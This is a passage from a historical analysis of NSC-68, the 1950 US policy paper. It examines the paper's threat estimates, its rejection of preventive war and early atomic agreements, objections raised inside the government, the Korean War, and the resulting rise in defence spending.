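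NSC-68 called for more American bombs to make sure that any retaliation was effective, but argued that numbers alone would not restore deterrence. The United States also had to be able to survive the first blow, which required radar warning, air defences, civil defence and larger forces of every other kind.

The CIA's analysts were much less worried that Moscow would risk a direct atomic attack. They thought Soviet leaders would probably first want virtual certainty of surprise, virtual certainty that the United States could not retaliate effectively, and a better aircraft than the Tu-4, the Soviet version of the American B-29 bomber. They also suggested that a dictatorship run entirely from Moscow might collapse if bombs destroyed its centre. They raised the possibility, which NSC-68 does not develop, that people might come to believe the threat of mutual retaliation would stop either side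 from using the bomb.

The intelligence chiefs of the State Department, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force all dissented strongly from the CIA paper, though on different grounds. The Army's intelligence chief wanted it withdrawn because it played down the threat. His Air Force counterpart declared that the country was already at war and needed an all-out effort to maintain "permanent military and political superiority". The State Department's intelligence chief made the best point. He had no evidence that Moscow was planning an attack, but he argued that this did not show Moscow had no intention of attacking. The practical test was whether an attack would look advantageous to the Soviet leaders at a given moment, and Soviet possession of the bomb might have changed the answer.

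NSC-68 applies much the same test. It repeats the judgment of NSC 20/4 that the Soviet leaders probably did not intend deliberate armed action against the United States, then plans for a time when such action might benefit them. That is a defensible way to plan, but its case then depends on how sure the Soviet leaders would have to be before attacking. The CIA's conditions seem more realistic on this point than NSC-68's talk of temptation, because a leader who wrongly counted on surprise would lose his capital.

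If the problem was vulnerable bombers, protecting them was a narrower remedy than a general buildup. The CIA paper called it essential to make American retaliatory bases and equipment at least partly invulnerable to surprise attack. NSC-68 lists protection of the retaliatory force among the benefits of a buildup, but a government that feared only a surprise attack could have spent its money on radar and on dispersing and sheltering its bombers. It would not obviously have needed larger armies in Europe.

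NSC-68 gives another reason for wanting the armies, which is probably the more solid part of its case. Chapter VII warns of "piecemeal aggression" by a Soviet government that counted on American reluctance to use atomic weapons unless the Soviets attacked the United States directly. The West was too weak to resist locally at several important places, so an attack there would force Washington to choose between giving way and turning it into a global war. This danger did not depend on the bomb forecast being exact, or on the Kremlin ever believing it could win with a single blow.

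### Why an open democracy needed a margin

NSC-68 argues that a democracy needs more than military parity with a rival dictatorship. A dictatorship acts quickly and in secret, and it can immediately exploit the weaknesses that a democracy reveals through slow, open debate. NSC-68 concludes that the United States could not safely operate "on a narrow margin of strength", and that a democracy could make up for its natural vulnerability only by keeping "clearly superior overall power in its most inclusive sense".

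NSC-68 uses the word "superior" in several senses. Superior overall power includes economic, political and moral strength as well as arms, and the United States could possess it alone or "in dependable combination" with its allies. Military superiority is narrower. NSC-68 describes containment as a policy of gradual coercion and calls it "no more than a policy of bluff" without superior military strength that was ready or could quickly become so. According to NSC-68, the United States already had atomic superiority but was going to lose the benefit of it.

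According to NSC-68's own statistics, the West already had superior overall power, with about four times the output of the Soviet bloc. The demand for superior power therefore makes sense only if it means power in use, and NSC-68 describes a wide gap of "unactualized power" between what the United States could do and what it was doing. That shifts the argument from having more power than the Soviet Union to mobilising more of the power the United States already had.

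The claim about democracy has a real basis. Secrecy does help a government that wants to strike first, and the Soviet atomic test had just shown how much Moscow could hide. But NSC-68 gives no idea how wide the margin had to be, so an official who wanted a larger budget could always call the existing margin too narrow. The same chapter credits American democracy with great strengths, describing American society as more cohesive than Soviet society and much less likely to have a revolution. NSC-68 does not consider whether those strengths might allow a smaller margin.

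### What superiority meant for the armed forces

Chapter IX gives a more definite standard for military superiority. It sets out the minimum that American forces, "in being or readily available", had to be able to do in a war:

- Defend the Western Hemisphere and essential allied areas, so that these could develop their capacity for war.
- Provide and protect a base for mobilisation while the country built the offensive forces it needed for victory.
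- Attack vital parts of the Soviet war economy, and so keep Soviet forces off balance until the West was ready for a full offensive.
- Defend the supply lines and bases that these tasks required.
- Give allies the aid they needed to play their part.

NSC-68 required the combined strength of the United States and its allies to be superior, "for at least these tasks", to whatever forces the Soviet Union and its satellites could use, from the start of a war to its end. The paper states that it was "not essential to match item for item", so the West did not need as many divisions or tanks as the Soviet Union, provided it could carry out the listed tasks.

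Unlike the demand for "clearly superior overall power", this standard has a limit, but it was still very demanding. The areas that needed an adequate defence included the United States and Canada, Britain and Western Europe, Alaska, the western Pacific, Africa, the Near and Middle East, and the long sea and air routes to all of them. NSC-68 does not rank these places, give the cost of defending them, or specify how many divisions, ships or aircraft would be adequate, so two officials could agree on every task and still disagree enormously about the forces needed.

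Technology had to make up for some of the difference in numbers. NSC-68 calls it "mandatory" to widen the American technical lead by making faster use of the scientific talent of the United States and its allies. But it describes the American margin in scientific research as "unclear", especially if the Soviets could draw on European scientists.

LeBaron, the Pentagon's atomic adviser, told the group on 27 February that a country with fewer men had to multiply them by technology, and that the logical result for the present was atomic weapons. By contrast, NSC-68 calls for a rapid increase in conventional forces, until the United States and its allies were "not so heavily dependent on atomic weapons". In his 1993 lecture, Nitze said the group had concluded that the net benefit of American nuclear forces would decline towards zero in the long run, as the Soviets acquired their own. The Cornell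 University Press biography is therefore right that NSC-68 did not propose to intimidate the Soviets with a vast nuclear arsenal.

NSC-68 called for stronger conventional forces to make the United States less dependent on atomic weapons and give a president something else to use. It also argued that the country had no alternative to producing more atomic weapons unless both sides could effectively eliminate them, and it favoured stockpiling hydrogen bombs if these worked and added significantly to American strength.

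According to the State Department record, Oppenheimer said that without the atomic bomb the United States had no military posture at all, and he asked whether five years of building up other forces might allow it to renounce using the bomb first. LeBaron answered that in five years it might instead be clear that nobody could defend Europe. NSC-68 rejects a promise not to use the bomb first for the time being, arguing that Moscow would read it as an admission of weakness and the allies as a sign that the United States meant to abandon them. It says the country could make the promise in good faith only once it was confident of achieving its objectives without atomic weapons.

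## The alternatives NSC-68 rejected: current policy, isolation, war and early agreement

A grave threat does not by itself justify a large buildup, so NSC-68 compared the buildup with other courses. Chapter IX, which Drew prints in full, lists four: continuing current policies with the programmes already planned, withdrawing into isolation, going to war, and building up the free world's strength faster than planned. NSC-68 recommended the fourth. It treated negotiation mainly as a way to win support for the buildup and to record its results, not as a separate course.

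### Current policy and isolation

NSC-68 supported the objectives of current policy but considered its programmes too small. If war came in the next few years, the United States could deliver a powerful atomic blow, but beyond that it and its allies would have to fight delaying actions while they rearmed. Even without war, piecemeal aggression would remain a danger, and the allies would lose confidence and drift towards neutrality. The United States would give ground "until we discover one day that we have sacrificed positions of vital interest", and would end up isolated without having decided to be.

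The military part of this argument is persuasive, but the prediction about the allies had less evidence behind it. NSC-68 cited "some indications" that European morale might decline, yet it also reported record production in Western Europe and credited American aid with checking communism there. It acknowledged that Moscow had changed course when it met both the will and the ability to resist. The West had shown both during the Berlin blockade with its existing forces.

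Deliberate isolation had some appeal because it would match commitments to forces by cutting the commitments, but NSC-68 rejected it on the grounds that strength is relative. If the United States withdrew, the Soviet Union would probably dominate most of Eurasia without a fight and acquire a potential "far superior to our own". Isolation was probably as dangerous as NSC-68 claimed, but its own statistics show that "far superior" was an exaggeration. The Soviet Union, its satellites and the European members of NATO together produced about $170 billion a year, against $250 billion for the United States, and 63 million tons of steel against 80 million. West Germany, Japan and China would have narrowed or closed the gap, and Moscow would have put a larger share of output into arms.

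NSC-68 also predicted that isolation would damage the United States from within. Some Americans would want peace on Soviet terms, and others would accept a regimented society to pay for defence. Eventually, many might favour a surprise attack on the Soviet Union out of desperation.

### Preventive war

Preventive war is an attack to stop a rival from growing stronger, when the rival has no attack under way. The historian Gentile writes that the idea became widespread after 1945 and influenced planning, although leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the thought of striking first. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Policy Planning Staff* (1949) show Acheson referring that November to a "school" that advocated dropping a bomb on the Russians.

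The argument became public in August 1950, four months after the drafters finished. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews gave a speech in Boston that praised the American revolutionaries as "aggressors for freedom", according to *What Are We Waiting For*, an account of the controversy. Time's *Background For War* reports that the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson over a similar proposal, and that Truman curbed official discussion of the subject.

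NSC-68's own premises lent considerable support to the case for war. If the Kremlin could never tolerate free societies, and its stockpile was growing towards 200 bombs, the United States might never be in a better position to fight. The drafters reported that some advocates of war also believed the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and was holding back its armies only out of expediency. Some added that democracies could probably not mobilise except in wartime, which the drafters called "a powerful argument in the light of history".

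NSC-68's practical objection to starting a war was that it would go badly. The United States could attack only with atomic weapons, and the drafters did not expect these to make the Kremlin capitulate. Soviet armies could still take most or all of Eurasia. A long war would follow and destroy the free institutions of Western Europe, a large part of what the United States wanted to protect.

The moral objection to a surprise attack was that many Americans would find it repugnant. They would probably support the war once it began, but responsibility for starting it would be "morally corrosive". Many would doubt that the war was just, or that their government had honestly tried for peace. These doubts would be more common abroad, especially in countries the Soviet Union had occupied as a result of the war. The United States would then struggle to build a decent international order, and victory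 would have brought it little closer to winning the conflict of ideas.

The practical objection to war was strongest in 1950 and would weaken during the buildup, which was supposed to provide the conventional forces that could hold Europe. The case against war would then rest mainly on the moral objection. That objection was partly a prediction about public opinion, which can change, but NSC-68's rule that force was a last resort gave it a firmer basis.

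NSC-68 rejected preventive war but allowed the United States to attack first if its attack was "demonstrably" a counter-attack to a blow that was "on its way or about to be delivered". It called for American forces alert enough to strike, if possible, before the Soviet blow landed. Strategists now usually call this pre-emption, which differs from preventive war in requiring evidence of an imminent attack. But NSC-68 also argued that a police state could prepare an attack in secret. A president would therefore probably have had ambiguous warning or none, and acting on a false alarm would have started the war that the paper ruled out.

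NSC-68 gave much less attention to threatening war. It said the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force acceptable agreements on Moscow. It gave no reason, but its case against preventive war would have supplied one, because if Moscow refused, Washington would have had to carry out the threat or back down.

### A buildup of unstated size

The remaining option was the rapid buildup. Besides more military spending and arms for allies, the drafters proposed covert operations to stir up revolt in selected satellite countries, civil defence, higher taxes and cuts in other federal spending. They admitted that the Kremlin might respond by starting a general war, but judged this a smaller risk than staying weak.

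Read literally, the four courses leave no gap, because the fourth includes any buildup faster than the one already planned, even a modest increase in conventional forces. But the drafters dismissed modest increases in a single sentence, saying that "half-measures will be more costly and more dangerous" because they would not prevent war and might invite it. They did not define a half-measure. Nitze said in 1953, in a passage quoted in the Cornell University Press biography, that the group had settled on about $50 billion a year for several years. They left the figure out because the other officials would never have agreed if it had been included.

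That was nearly four times Truman's ceiling of $13 billion. A programme of perhaps $20 billion or $25 billion would have fallen in between, with better air defences, protected bombers and some additional divisions for Europe. It might have been inadequate, since a force too weak to hold could provoke an attack without deterring one. But Nitze had told Oppenheimer that $40 billion of conventional arms would still leave Western Europe heavily outnumbered, so by a strict enough test the full programme would have been inadequate too. A reader who accepted every criticism of current policy could not tell from chapter IX whether the remedy was another $5 billion a year or another $37 billion.

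### International control of atomic weapons

The other way to reduce the atomic danger was to eliminate the weapons by agreement. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) laid the groundwork for an American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of it to the United Nations that year, and it developed into what officials called the UN plan. Forty countries approved the plan in 1948 (Hickerson, 1950, *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for United Nations Affairs*), but the Soviet Union refused it.

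Under the UN plan, the authority would own and operate everything from the uranium mine to the last use of the fissionable material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb. NSC-68 accepted the view that inspection alone was not enough. If national governments ran the reactors, inspectors would have to watch for small diversions of material from lawful work. Under the plan, any large reactor run by a national government would itself be a violation.

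Acheson and the State Department's planners had agreed in November 1949 that under any system of control, even a perfect one, a war would become atomic within about one and a half to two and a half years. Control could offer only warning, and the amount depended on what the two sides gave up, according to chapter VIII in the text that Drew reprints.

| Step | What it would gain |
|---|---|
| Dismantling bombs and destroying their casings and firing mechanisms | Little time, because these are easy to make secretly and quick to assemble |
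| Eliminating stocks of fissionable material and controlling new production | War could not begin with a surprise atomic attack |
| Destroying every plant able to make large amounts of it | An appreciable delay, at the cost of some peaceful uses of atomic energy |
| Controlling raw materials as well | Possibly a longer delay |

According to the State Department record, members of the drafting group spoke of about a year's warning at their meeting on 10 March. Gordon Arneson of the State Department noted that it would now be shorter, since the Russians knew how to make a bomb. Smyth explained that inspectors might miss the cores of finished bombs hidden in caves, and that no radiation detector would pick up gaseous diffusion, one of the processes for producing bomb-grade uranium. With great difficulty and at enormous cost, a government might even conceal a plant that needed heavy cooling,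 so the best clue might be a large supply of water. Nitze worried more about secret new production than about hidden old bombs. But the Soviet test had made inspection easier in one respect, because Moscow could no longer say it had nothing to inspect. Smyth thought inspectors would find leads to other plants more easily once they were inside the known ones.

The drafters concluded that control would have to wait for "a genuine and drastic change in Soviet policies". The UN plan required free access to the whole Soviet Union, which they considered incompatible with the Soviet system as it stood. It also required an authority that Moscow could not dominate, and they expected Moscow to regard any such body as a tool of the United States.

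This was a realistic account of why Moscow refused, but waiting for Soviet policy to change would make an agreement much harder to verify. NSC-68 acknowledged that a larger Soviet stockpile would make it possible to hide more material, so "the earlier an agreement is consummated the greater the security it would offer". On its forecast, a Soviet government that concealed a tenth of its bombs would have hidden one or two in mid-1950 and twenty in mid-1954.

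Kennan's planners had looked for an agreement that would be easier to obtain. A draft paper of January 1950 proposed a temporary arrangement based on the "suppression formula" of Arthur Squires and Cuthbert Daniel, who had advocated an international moratorium on atomic power. Inspectors would have had less to police with no large reactors running. Hickerson objected that Moscow would find the necessary inspections no more acceptable than those in the UN plan, and he wanted cuts in the Soviet army in return for giving up America's chief offensive weapon. NSC-68 follows him on both points. Barnard, who had helped write the 1946 report, had come to doubt that an agreement on atomic weapons alone would do much for American security, but he thought a package that covered other issues was well worth trying.

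### The promise not to use atomic weapons first

A promise to use atomic weapons only in retaliation required neither inspectors nor Soviet consent. In a memorandum of 17 January 1950, quoted in the Cornell University Press biography, Nitze wanted the coming review to start with a presumption in favour of such a promise.

NSC-68 pointed to the West's weakness in conventional arms and also argued that restraint would not keep a war from becoming atomic. If the Soviet Union had the stockpile forecast for 1954, its leaders would be very unlikely to refrain from using it unless they were confident of winning by other means. Only overwhelming American atomic superiority and command of the air might deter them.

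Supporters of a promise not to use atomic weapons first hoped that it would make a Soviet atomic attack less likely. According to the State Department, Oppenheimer had argued on 27 February that the Russians had an incentive to use their bomb first because they knew the United States would use its own in a war. The drafters replied that the Kremlin would pay more attention to American capabilities than to American declarations. That is a good answer to a promise made on its own, but a weaker one to Oppenheimer's idea of building up other forces first, which would have made the promise believable.

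### Negotiation from strength

The drafters believed that an agreement could only reflect the balance of power behind it, and that the balance was moving against the West. They therefore thought a general settlement in 1950 would be unacceptable, "if not disastrous". They wanted the West to build up its strength before negotiating, and expected the eventual agreements to record a Soviet retreat already under way.

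They did not want to refuse talks in the meantime. In March 1950, in a speech at Berkeley, Acheson had listed seven changes in Soviet conduct that would make coexistence possible:

- peace treaties with Austria, Germany and Japan, and less pressure in the Far East
- withdrawal of Soviet forces and influence from the satellites
- cooperation in the United Nations
- control of atomic energy and of conventional arms
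- an end to indirect aggression
- proper treatment of American officials
- more access to the Soviet Union for foreign people and ideas

NSC-68 stated that for some time after the buildup began, any offer to negotiate on these lines "could be only a tactic". The offer would win public support and reduce the immediate risk of war. If Moscow rejected fair terms, its refusal would help keep the public behind the buildup.

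Nitze told the drafting group that he wanted real talks to succeed but thought they could only if the United States negotiated from strength. Smyth saw no harm in trying earlier, even if the attempt failed. Nitze answered that Moscow might make an offer that looked attractive, such as periodic inspections in place of the Baruch plan, and that rejecting it would divide Americans. His answer is awkward because it treats a Soviet concession on inspection as a public relations problem.

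At the State Department meeting in November 1949, Acheson himself had suggested something bolder, an 18-to-24-month moratorium on the hydrogen bomb, "bilateral if possible, unilateral if necessary". The two governments would use the time to draft treaties one by one, on atomic weapons, conventional arms, Germany, Japan and subversion, and only then look at them as a whole. If no agreement was in sight at the end, the United States would go ahead with both atomic and hydrogen bombs. The moratorium was a gamble because, by Nitze's later account, the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme was starting at about that time. But it had a fixed end and did not affect the existing American stockpile. Truman's decision of 31 January ruled out the moratorium but not the series of treaties, which chapter IX never examines.

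In 1950, Moscow could have accepted very little that met NSC-68's standard. The drafters described their terms as fair, but also said that Soviet compliance would amount to a change in the Soviet system. They presumed that for some time the Kremlin would sign only agreements it could profit from breaking, so Soviet acceptance would be grounds for suspicion. Even if Moscow agreed to effective control of both atomic and conventional arms without changing its other policies, the United States would "have to consider very carefully" whether to accept.

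Kennan had warned at the November meeting against pushing the Russians towards a closed door. He did not expect them to leave Eastern Europe while its countries could only join the American camp and there was no compromise over Germany. NSC-68 accepted in principle that containment should let Moscow retreat without losing face. But it dismissed a neutral Germany or Japan as "unreal", and proposed to bring western Germany, Japan and Austria into the Western system by separate agreements if necessary.

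NSC-68 set a looser standard for future agreements. Once Western conventional forces could hold off a Soviet attack, the United States could seek agreements "in any order", provided it could enforce them or detect and respond to violations. An exchange such as a troop withdrawal from Austria, which Moscow agreed to in 1955, could meet that standard. But NSC-68 never specified how much strength would be enough, and a Soviet government following the same rule would have put off negotiating whenever the Americans felt ready.

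## Objections, the Korean War and the rise in military spending

NSC-68 reached Truman in April 1950 without a cost estimate. By May 1951, Congress had voted $48.2 billion for the armed services in a single fiscal year, compared with the roughly $13 billion Truman had planned. Officials who read the paper in the spring of 1950 raised serious objections to its reasoning, but the Korean War led to the increase in spending before the paper's supporters had fully answered them. The State Department later published many of these objections in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, its series of diplomatic documents.

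### Objections inside the government

Kennan objected before a draft of NSC-68 was finished. In a memorandum he drafted for Acheson on 17 February, he saw "little justification" for the impression that the Cold War had suddenly turned against the United States. The communist victory in China had been coming for a long time, and the Soviet bomb had only come a year or two earlier than expected. Kennan also believed that Moscow's best hopes in Europe had been political. In the State Department's *Foreign Service Dispatch 116* (1952), which he wrote as ambassador in Moscow, he explained that communists in France and Italy had gained influence through the wartime resistance and the liberation, so the Kremlin had good reason to hope for communist domination of Western Europe within three to five years. More American divisions would have done little to reduce that influence.

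Nitze thought the timing of the bomb mattered a great deal because it had made Moscow bolder. In February he told his staff that the Joint Chiefs now informally believed the Soviet Union could begin a major attack without the usual signs of mobilisation. He also saw signs that the Kremlin was no longer content to wait for capitalism to collapse, though the Cornell University Press biography says it is not entirely clear what those signs were.

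Bohlen, then at the embassy in Paris, wrote to Nitze on 5 April that NSC-68 oversimplified the problem by calling world domination the Kremlin's fundamental design. He argued that if the Soviet leaders put that aim above everything else, they would run great risks for it, and war would be inevitable. In his view, they wanted first to maintain their regime at home, and then to extend it as far as they could without seriously endangering it.

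Acheson answered this in his memoir, *Present at the Creation* (1969). He did not deny that Stalin might put the survival of the regime first. But he thought this affected only how much risk of all-out war Moscow would accept when it probed a weak spot, and he didn't think the difference was very great. This was a poor answer, because the size of the buildup depended on how much risk Moscow would accept. Leaders who mainly wanted to protect their regime would probably take fewer chances than leaders bent on conquest, so a smaller force might have deterred them.

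Willard Thorp, the assistant secretary of state for economic affairs, challenged a claim in the draft that the Soviet Union was steadily catching up with American economic strength. On 5 April he told Acheson that, on the evidence, "the actual gap is widening in our favor". He also suspected that some of what the drafters counted as Soviet investment for war had gone into housing.

Thorp and the drafters were partly talking about different gaps. By NSC-68's figures, the United States invested about $34 billion in 1949 and the Soviet Union about $17 billion, so Thorp had good reason to think the gap in dollars was growing. But the smaller Soviet economy could grow faster by percentage and still fall further behind in dollars. If Soviet output grew by 6 per cent and American output by 3 per cent, the Soviet Union would add about $4 billion in a year and the United States $7.5 billion. The drafters'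 better reply was that the United States had unused power. This supported spending more on defence but did not show that the Soviet Union was catching up.

On 8 May, William Schaub of the Bureau of the Budget, which prepared the president's budget, wrote the most thorough criticism. He thought the "neat dichotomy" between slavery and freedom did not describe the world or the choices many people had. He argued that communism attracted people whose own governments were despotic or corrupt, and that American military strength would not win them over. He thought the paper's gravest error was to underrate economic and social change. He also doubted that the United States was as weak as the paper claimed.

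The drafters could answer that NSC-68 called for economic aid and for the "practical affirmation" of American values at home and abroad. But they had not said how the money should be divided, and Nitze's private estimates implied that most of it would go to arms. Schaub's point was strongest in Asia, where anger at landlords and colonial rulers did not depend on Soviet encouragement, and weaker in Germany, where land reform would not have stopped a Soviet army.

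Other State Department officials mostly agreed with the paper but wanted changes. Thompson pointed out that the drafts recommended sharp increases in military spending, military aid and economic aid without describing the existing programmes. He proposed a high-level board to examine the conclusions, with members from the cabinet, Congress and the scientific world. Raymond Hare, the acting head of Near Eastern, South Asian and African affairs, agreed that a more rapid buildup was needed. But Hare (1950), in *Memorandum by the Acting Assistant Secretary of State*, asked whether China would strengthen the Soviet Union as much as people feared. He suggested that further expansion might, beyond some point, do Moscow more harm than good.

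Hare's question challenged the principle that a defeat anywhere was a defeat everywhere. If some conquests were more of a burden than a benefit to the Soviet Union, the United States could safely ignore some losses. The final version of NSC-68 did not adopt the idea.

### The missing price

Truman reacted cautiously. On 12 April he sent the paper to the National Security Council and asked for "a clearer indication of the programs which are envisaged in the Report", with their probable cost. He also brought in the officials responsible for the budget and the economy. Drew explains that NSC-68 did not make clear which defence programmes to speed up, although its drafters had plainly rejected Truman's existing spending limit.

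Nitze admitted in 1953 that he had left out the cost because a figure of $50 billion a year would have lost him the other officials' agreement. He gave a more innocent explanation in *Oral History Interview with Paul H. Nitze* (McKinzie, 1975), saying that a proper estimate would have taken hundreds of people, so the drafters left it for a later stage. His own rough calculation had come to about $40 billion a year for defence and economic programmes together. He told Acheson the figure, but doubted that Acheson had passed it on to the president.

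Both explanations may be true, since ten men could not have costed every ship and air base. But they could have given a range, as they did for the Soviet bomb stockpile. The earlier explanation is more convincing because it was given closer to the events and is less flattering to Nitze.

Those sums were enormous by the standards of 1950. *Book of Numbers*, an article about the budget that Truman had just sent to Congress, put total federal spending at $42.4 billion. Defence, foreign commitments, veterans' benefits and payments on the national debt accounted for 71 per cent of that. Everything else cost about $12 billion, so abolishing all of it would not have paid for the increase Nitze had in mind.

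The agencies began to produce estimates in May. The National Security Resources Board, which planned how to mobilise the economy for war, collected the first figures:

- Economic and military aid to other countries would cost between $4.7 billion and $7.1 billion a year.
- Civil defence would cost about $14.7 billion over seven years.
- A bigger stockpile of strategic materials would need $4.5 billion in new authority to buy.

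The board's only figure for the armed forces, by far the largest item, was the current budget of $13.7 billion. The Pentagon had not yet supplied a programme.

The same document, the National Security Resources Board's *Comments on NSC/68 Programs*, shows that the agencies still disagreed about whether the Soviet Union could attack by 1954 and whether it would want to. NSC-68 had predicted serious damage in 1954, but the board wrote of a "lethal" blow and saw a strong possibility that Moscow would strike. It also believed that no amount of money could make American defences more than half effective by then. On that view, the best protection was a bomber force that could deal the Soviet Union a lethal blow too.

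### Keyserling's answer to the fear of ruin

Truman and many people in Congress feared that heavy spending on arms would damage the economy. Leon Keyserling, who led the president's Council of Economic Advisers, thought economic growth could pay for most of it. According to EconoSpeak's *Dynamic Scouring II* (2015), Keyserling said he had privately advised Nitze to pay for the buildup by "siphoning off" part of the growth it would produce. He believed that Truman did not know this. If his account is right, the president had unknowingly asked Keyserling to help review an argument that Keyserling had helped shape.

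He started from NSC-68's finding that the American economy had slack. Military orders would put some of the unemployed to work and raise total output. The government could tax part of the increase and leave the rest to civilians. NSC-68 cited the Second World War as evidence. Adjusted for price changes, American consumption was about a fifth higher in 1944 than in 1939, even though the government was taking a much larger share of output.

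By the drafters' own figures, if annual output rose from $250 billion to $300 billion, the government could spend an extra $30 billion on security and leave the other $20 billion of the increase for everything else. Nobody would have to accept a lower standard of living.

But the country could put its idle workers back to work only once. After that, the economy would grow at its ordinary pace, and another large increase in arms would have to come out of civilian consumption or investment. Some materials were also scarce regardless of the state of the economy. The armed services had asked for so much aluminium and copper in 1949 that the National Security Resources Board had judged their requirements infeasible. At the end of March 1950, the government held 40,000 tons of aluminium against a stockpile target of about 3 million.

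Keyserling seems to have recognised limits to his argument. In August he told officials that the Council might need to revise its view of the economic effects if they made the programmes very much larger. By December they had done so, and the Council called its annual report to Truman *The Economics of National Defense* (1950).

### Korea and Truman's approval

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, while Nitze was camping in Canada. Truman decided within days to send American forces. Nitze had listed Korea in February among the places where Moscow might test American resolve, but he at first thought intervention was a mistake because the United States lacked the forces for it. He complained that intelligence analysts had said the Soviets were likely to attack anywhere at any moment, but had also said they might not.

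Nearly everyone in the administration assumed that Moscow was behind the invasion, and it reminded many of them of Hitler's attack on Poland. The invasion matched NSC-68's warning about piecemeal aggression much better than its forecast of a surprise atomic attack. A communist army had crossed a border in a place the United States was poorly prepared to defend, and Washington had to choose quickly between giving way and fighting. Critics such as Schaub could still say that arms would not cure the discontent behind communism, but they could no longer argue that open military aggression was a remote danger.

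In the spring, officials had asked whether a large buildup was necessary, but attitudes had changed by late August. Lay (1950), in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council*, recorded a meeting on 22 August between senior officials and the committee working on the programmes, whose members included Nitze and Schaub. Those present generally agreed that the draft programmes would not achieve NSC-68's objectives fast enough, and they doubted above all that the military plans were adequate. They told the Pentagon to prepare larger ones and asked Truman for two more weeks.

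In September, Truman dismissed Louis Johnson and brought Marshall back to run the Defense Department. On 30 September he approved the conclusions of NSC-68 as policy for the next four or five years, but he did not approve a total cost and asked for more work on the estimates. Nitze later remembered the approval as coming in April, when Truman had asked only for further study.

American troops were advancing in Korea when Truman signed, and the war seemed nearly over. Then in late November a large Chinese army attacked and drove them back. The NSC produced a revised programme on 8 December, and Truman approved it on 14 December as the basis for the buildup. Two days later he proclaimed a national emergency. The new programme aimed to have the main forces ready by mid-1952 instead of 1954. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Annual Economic Review* (1951) described the American response as a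 "partial" mobilisation followed by an "intensified" one.

### Requests, appropriations and outlays

Writers on NSC-68 give very different figures for the rise in spending, often because they mix requests, appropriations and outlays. A request is what the president asks Congress for, an appropriation is the authority to spend that Congress grants, and an outlay is the money the Treasury pays. Appropriations and outlays differed greatly in 1950 because Congress could authorise a bomber in one year and the government might not finish paying for it until several years later.

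Truman's original request for the armed services in fiscal year 1951, which ran from July 1950 to June 1951, was about $13 billion. He asked for more than $10 billion extra in July and another $16.8 billion at the beginning of December. Congress granted the money in stages:

| Appropriation for fiscal year 1951 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Regular appropriation, September 1950 | 13.3 |
| Supplement, September 1950 | 11.7 |
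| Supplement, January 1951 | 16.8 |
| Supplement, May 1951 | 6.4 |
| Total | 48.2 |

The armed services could not spend the money nearly as quickly as it was authorised. The government's historical budget tables put outlays on national defence at $13.7 billion in fiscal year 1950, $23.6 billion in 1951, $46.1 billion in 1952 and $52.8 billion in 1953. Authority to spend more than tripled within a year, but outlays took until the second year to do so.

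The Council on Foreign Relations writes that the United States spent $58 billion on defence in fiscal year 1951. Actual defence spending must have been lower, because the entire federal government spent only about $46 billion that year. The $58 billion figure is also about $10 billion more than Congress appropriated for the armed services, so it may include foreign aid and other security programmes.

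Nitze's private estimates were close to what the government eventually spent. But he had proposed $50 billion a year without expecting a war in Korea. The outlays of 1952 and 1953 included the cost of that war, so they do not show what his programme would have cost in peacetime.

### Persuading officials and the public

The effort to win support had begun well before the Korean War. *Summary of the main points concerning the relationship between US and USSR* (Love, 1950) notes that in February 1950 Acheson started telling audiences that agreements with Moscow were useless unless they recorded an existing situation. His example was Berlin, where the Soviets had violated earlier agreements on American rights. Acheson was making NSC-68's argument about negotiation in public two months before the president received the paper.

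The drafters also took advice on how to sell NSC-68. Robert Lovett, a banker and former under secretary of state, told them in March to use simple "Hemingway sentences". If Americans could sell "every useless article known to man in large quantities", he said, they should be able to sell their own story. The drafters wanted well-known citizens to put the paper's themes into language the public would understand.

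In an April memorandum to Acheson, Edward Barrett, the assistant secretary of state for public affairs, argued that the government should have its proposals ready before it began what he called a psychological "scare campaign". He guessed that it might take only about ten days to make the public aware of the danger, and if the government had no proposals by then, it would frighten people without offering them anything to do. Hare wanted the government to appeal to people's hearts as well as their minds, and to turn the Cold War into a "warm war" by giving it principles.

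NSC-68 itself said that Americans could reach a consensus only if the government published enough information for "an intelligent popular opinion" to form. Nitze hoped that Truman would release much of the text. Truman instead ordered that nobody publicise it without his approval, and the public heard its conclusions in speeches without seeing the estimates behind them. People outside the government could not have asked why the forecast for 1954 had no range, or what a dollar of Soviet spending was worth.

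Acheson wrote in his memoir that the purpose of NSC-68 was "to so bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" that Truman could make a decision and officials would carry it out. Nitze disliked this description and insisted that the paper was strategy. But in 1953 he had said that his aim was to start a political campaign for more defence money.

In the same book, Acheson defended simplification, arguing that a public official who wants support for a policy is not writing a doctoral thesis and that "qualification must give way to simplicity of statement". The State Department's staff had estimated that an average citizen might give foreign affairs ten minutes a day. If he and his colleagues had made their points "clearer than truth", he wrote, they were only doing what most educators do.

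This is a much more convincing defence of speeches than of NSC-68, since a speech that includes every qualification will persuade nobody. The readers of the secret paper were a small number of officials who had the time and the duty to consider the details, and who were best placed to correct a mistake. Bohlen, Thorp and Schaub had each supplied a qualification that affected how much the country should spend, but a paper written to overwhelm its readers left little room for these qualifications.

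The best-organised campaign came from outside the government. James Conant, the president of Harvard University, had advised Nitze's drafting group. On 12 December 1950 he announced the Committee on the Present Danger with Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the war, and Tracy Voorhees, a former under secretary of the Army. Its members were prominent citizens who wanted compulsory military service for young men and more American troops in Europe. They made their case in newspapers and a series of national radio broadcasts.

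The committee's main opponents were Republicans. In a broadcast on 20 December, former president Herbert Hoover proposed that the United States concentrate on defending the Western Hemisphere, and Senator Robert Taft objected to sending troops to Europe without congressional consent. The dispute became known as the Great Debate. In April 1951 the Senate supported sending four more divisions, but asked Truman to seek its approval before sending any others. It is hard to say how much the committee contributed to this result. Congress had approved most of the new defence money for the year before its broadcasts could have had much effect, and the fighting in Korea was in the newspapers every day.

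### The buildup without Korea

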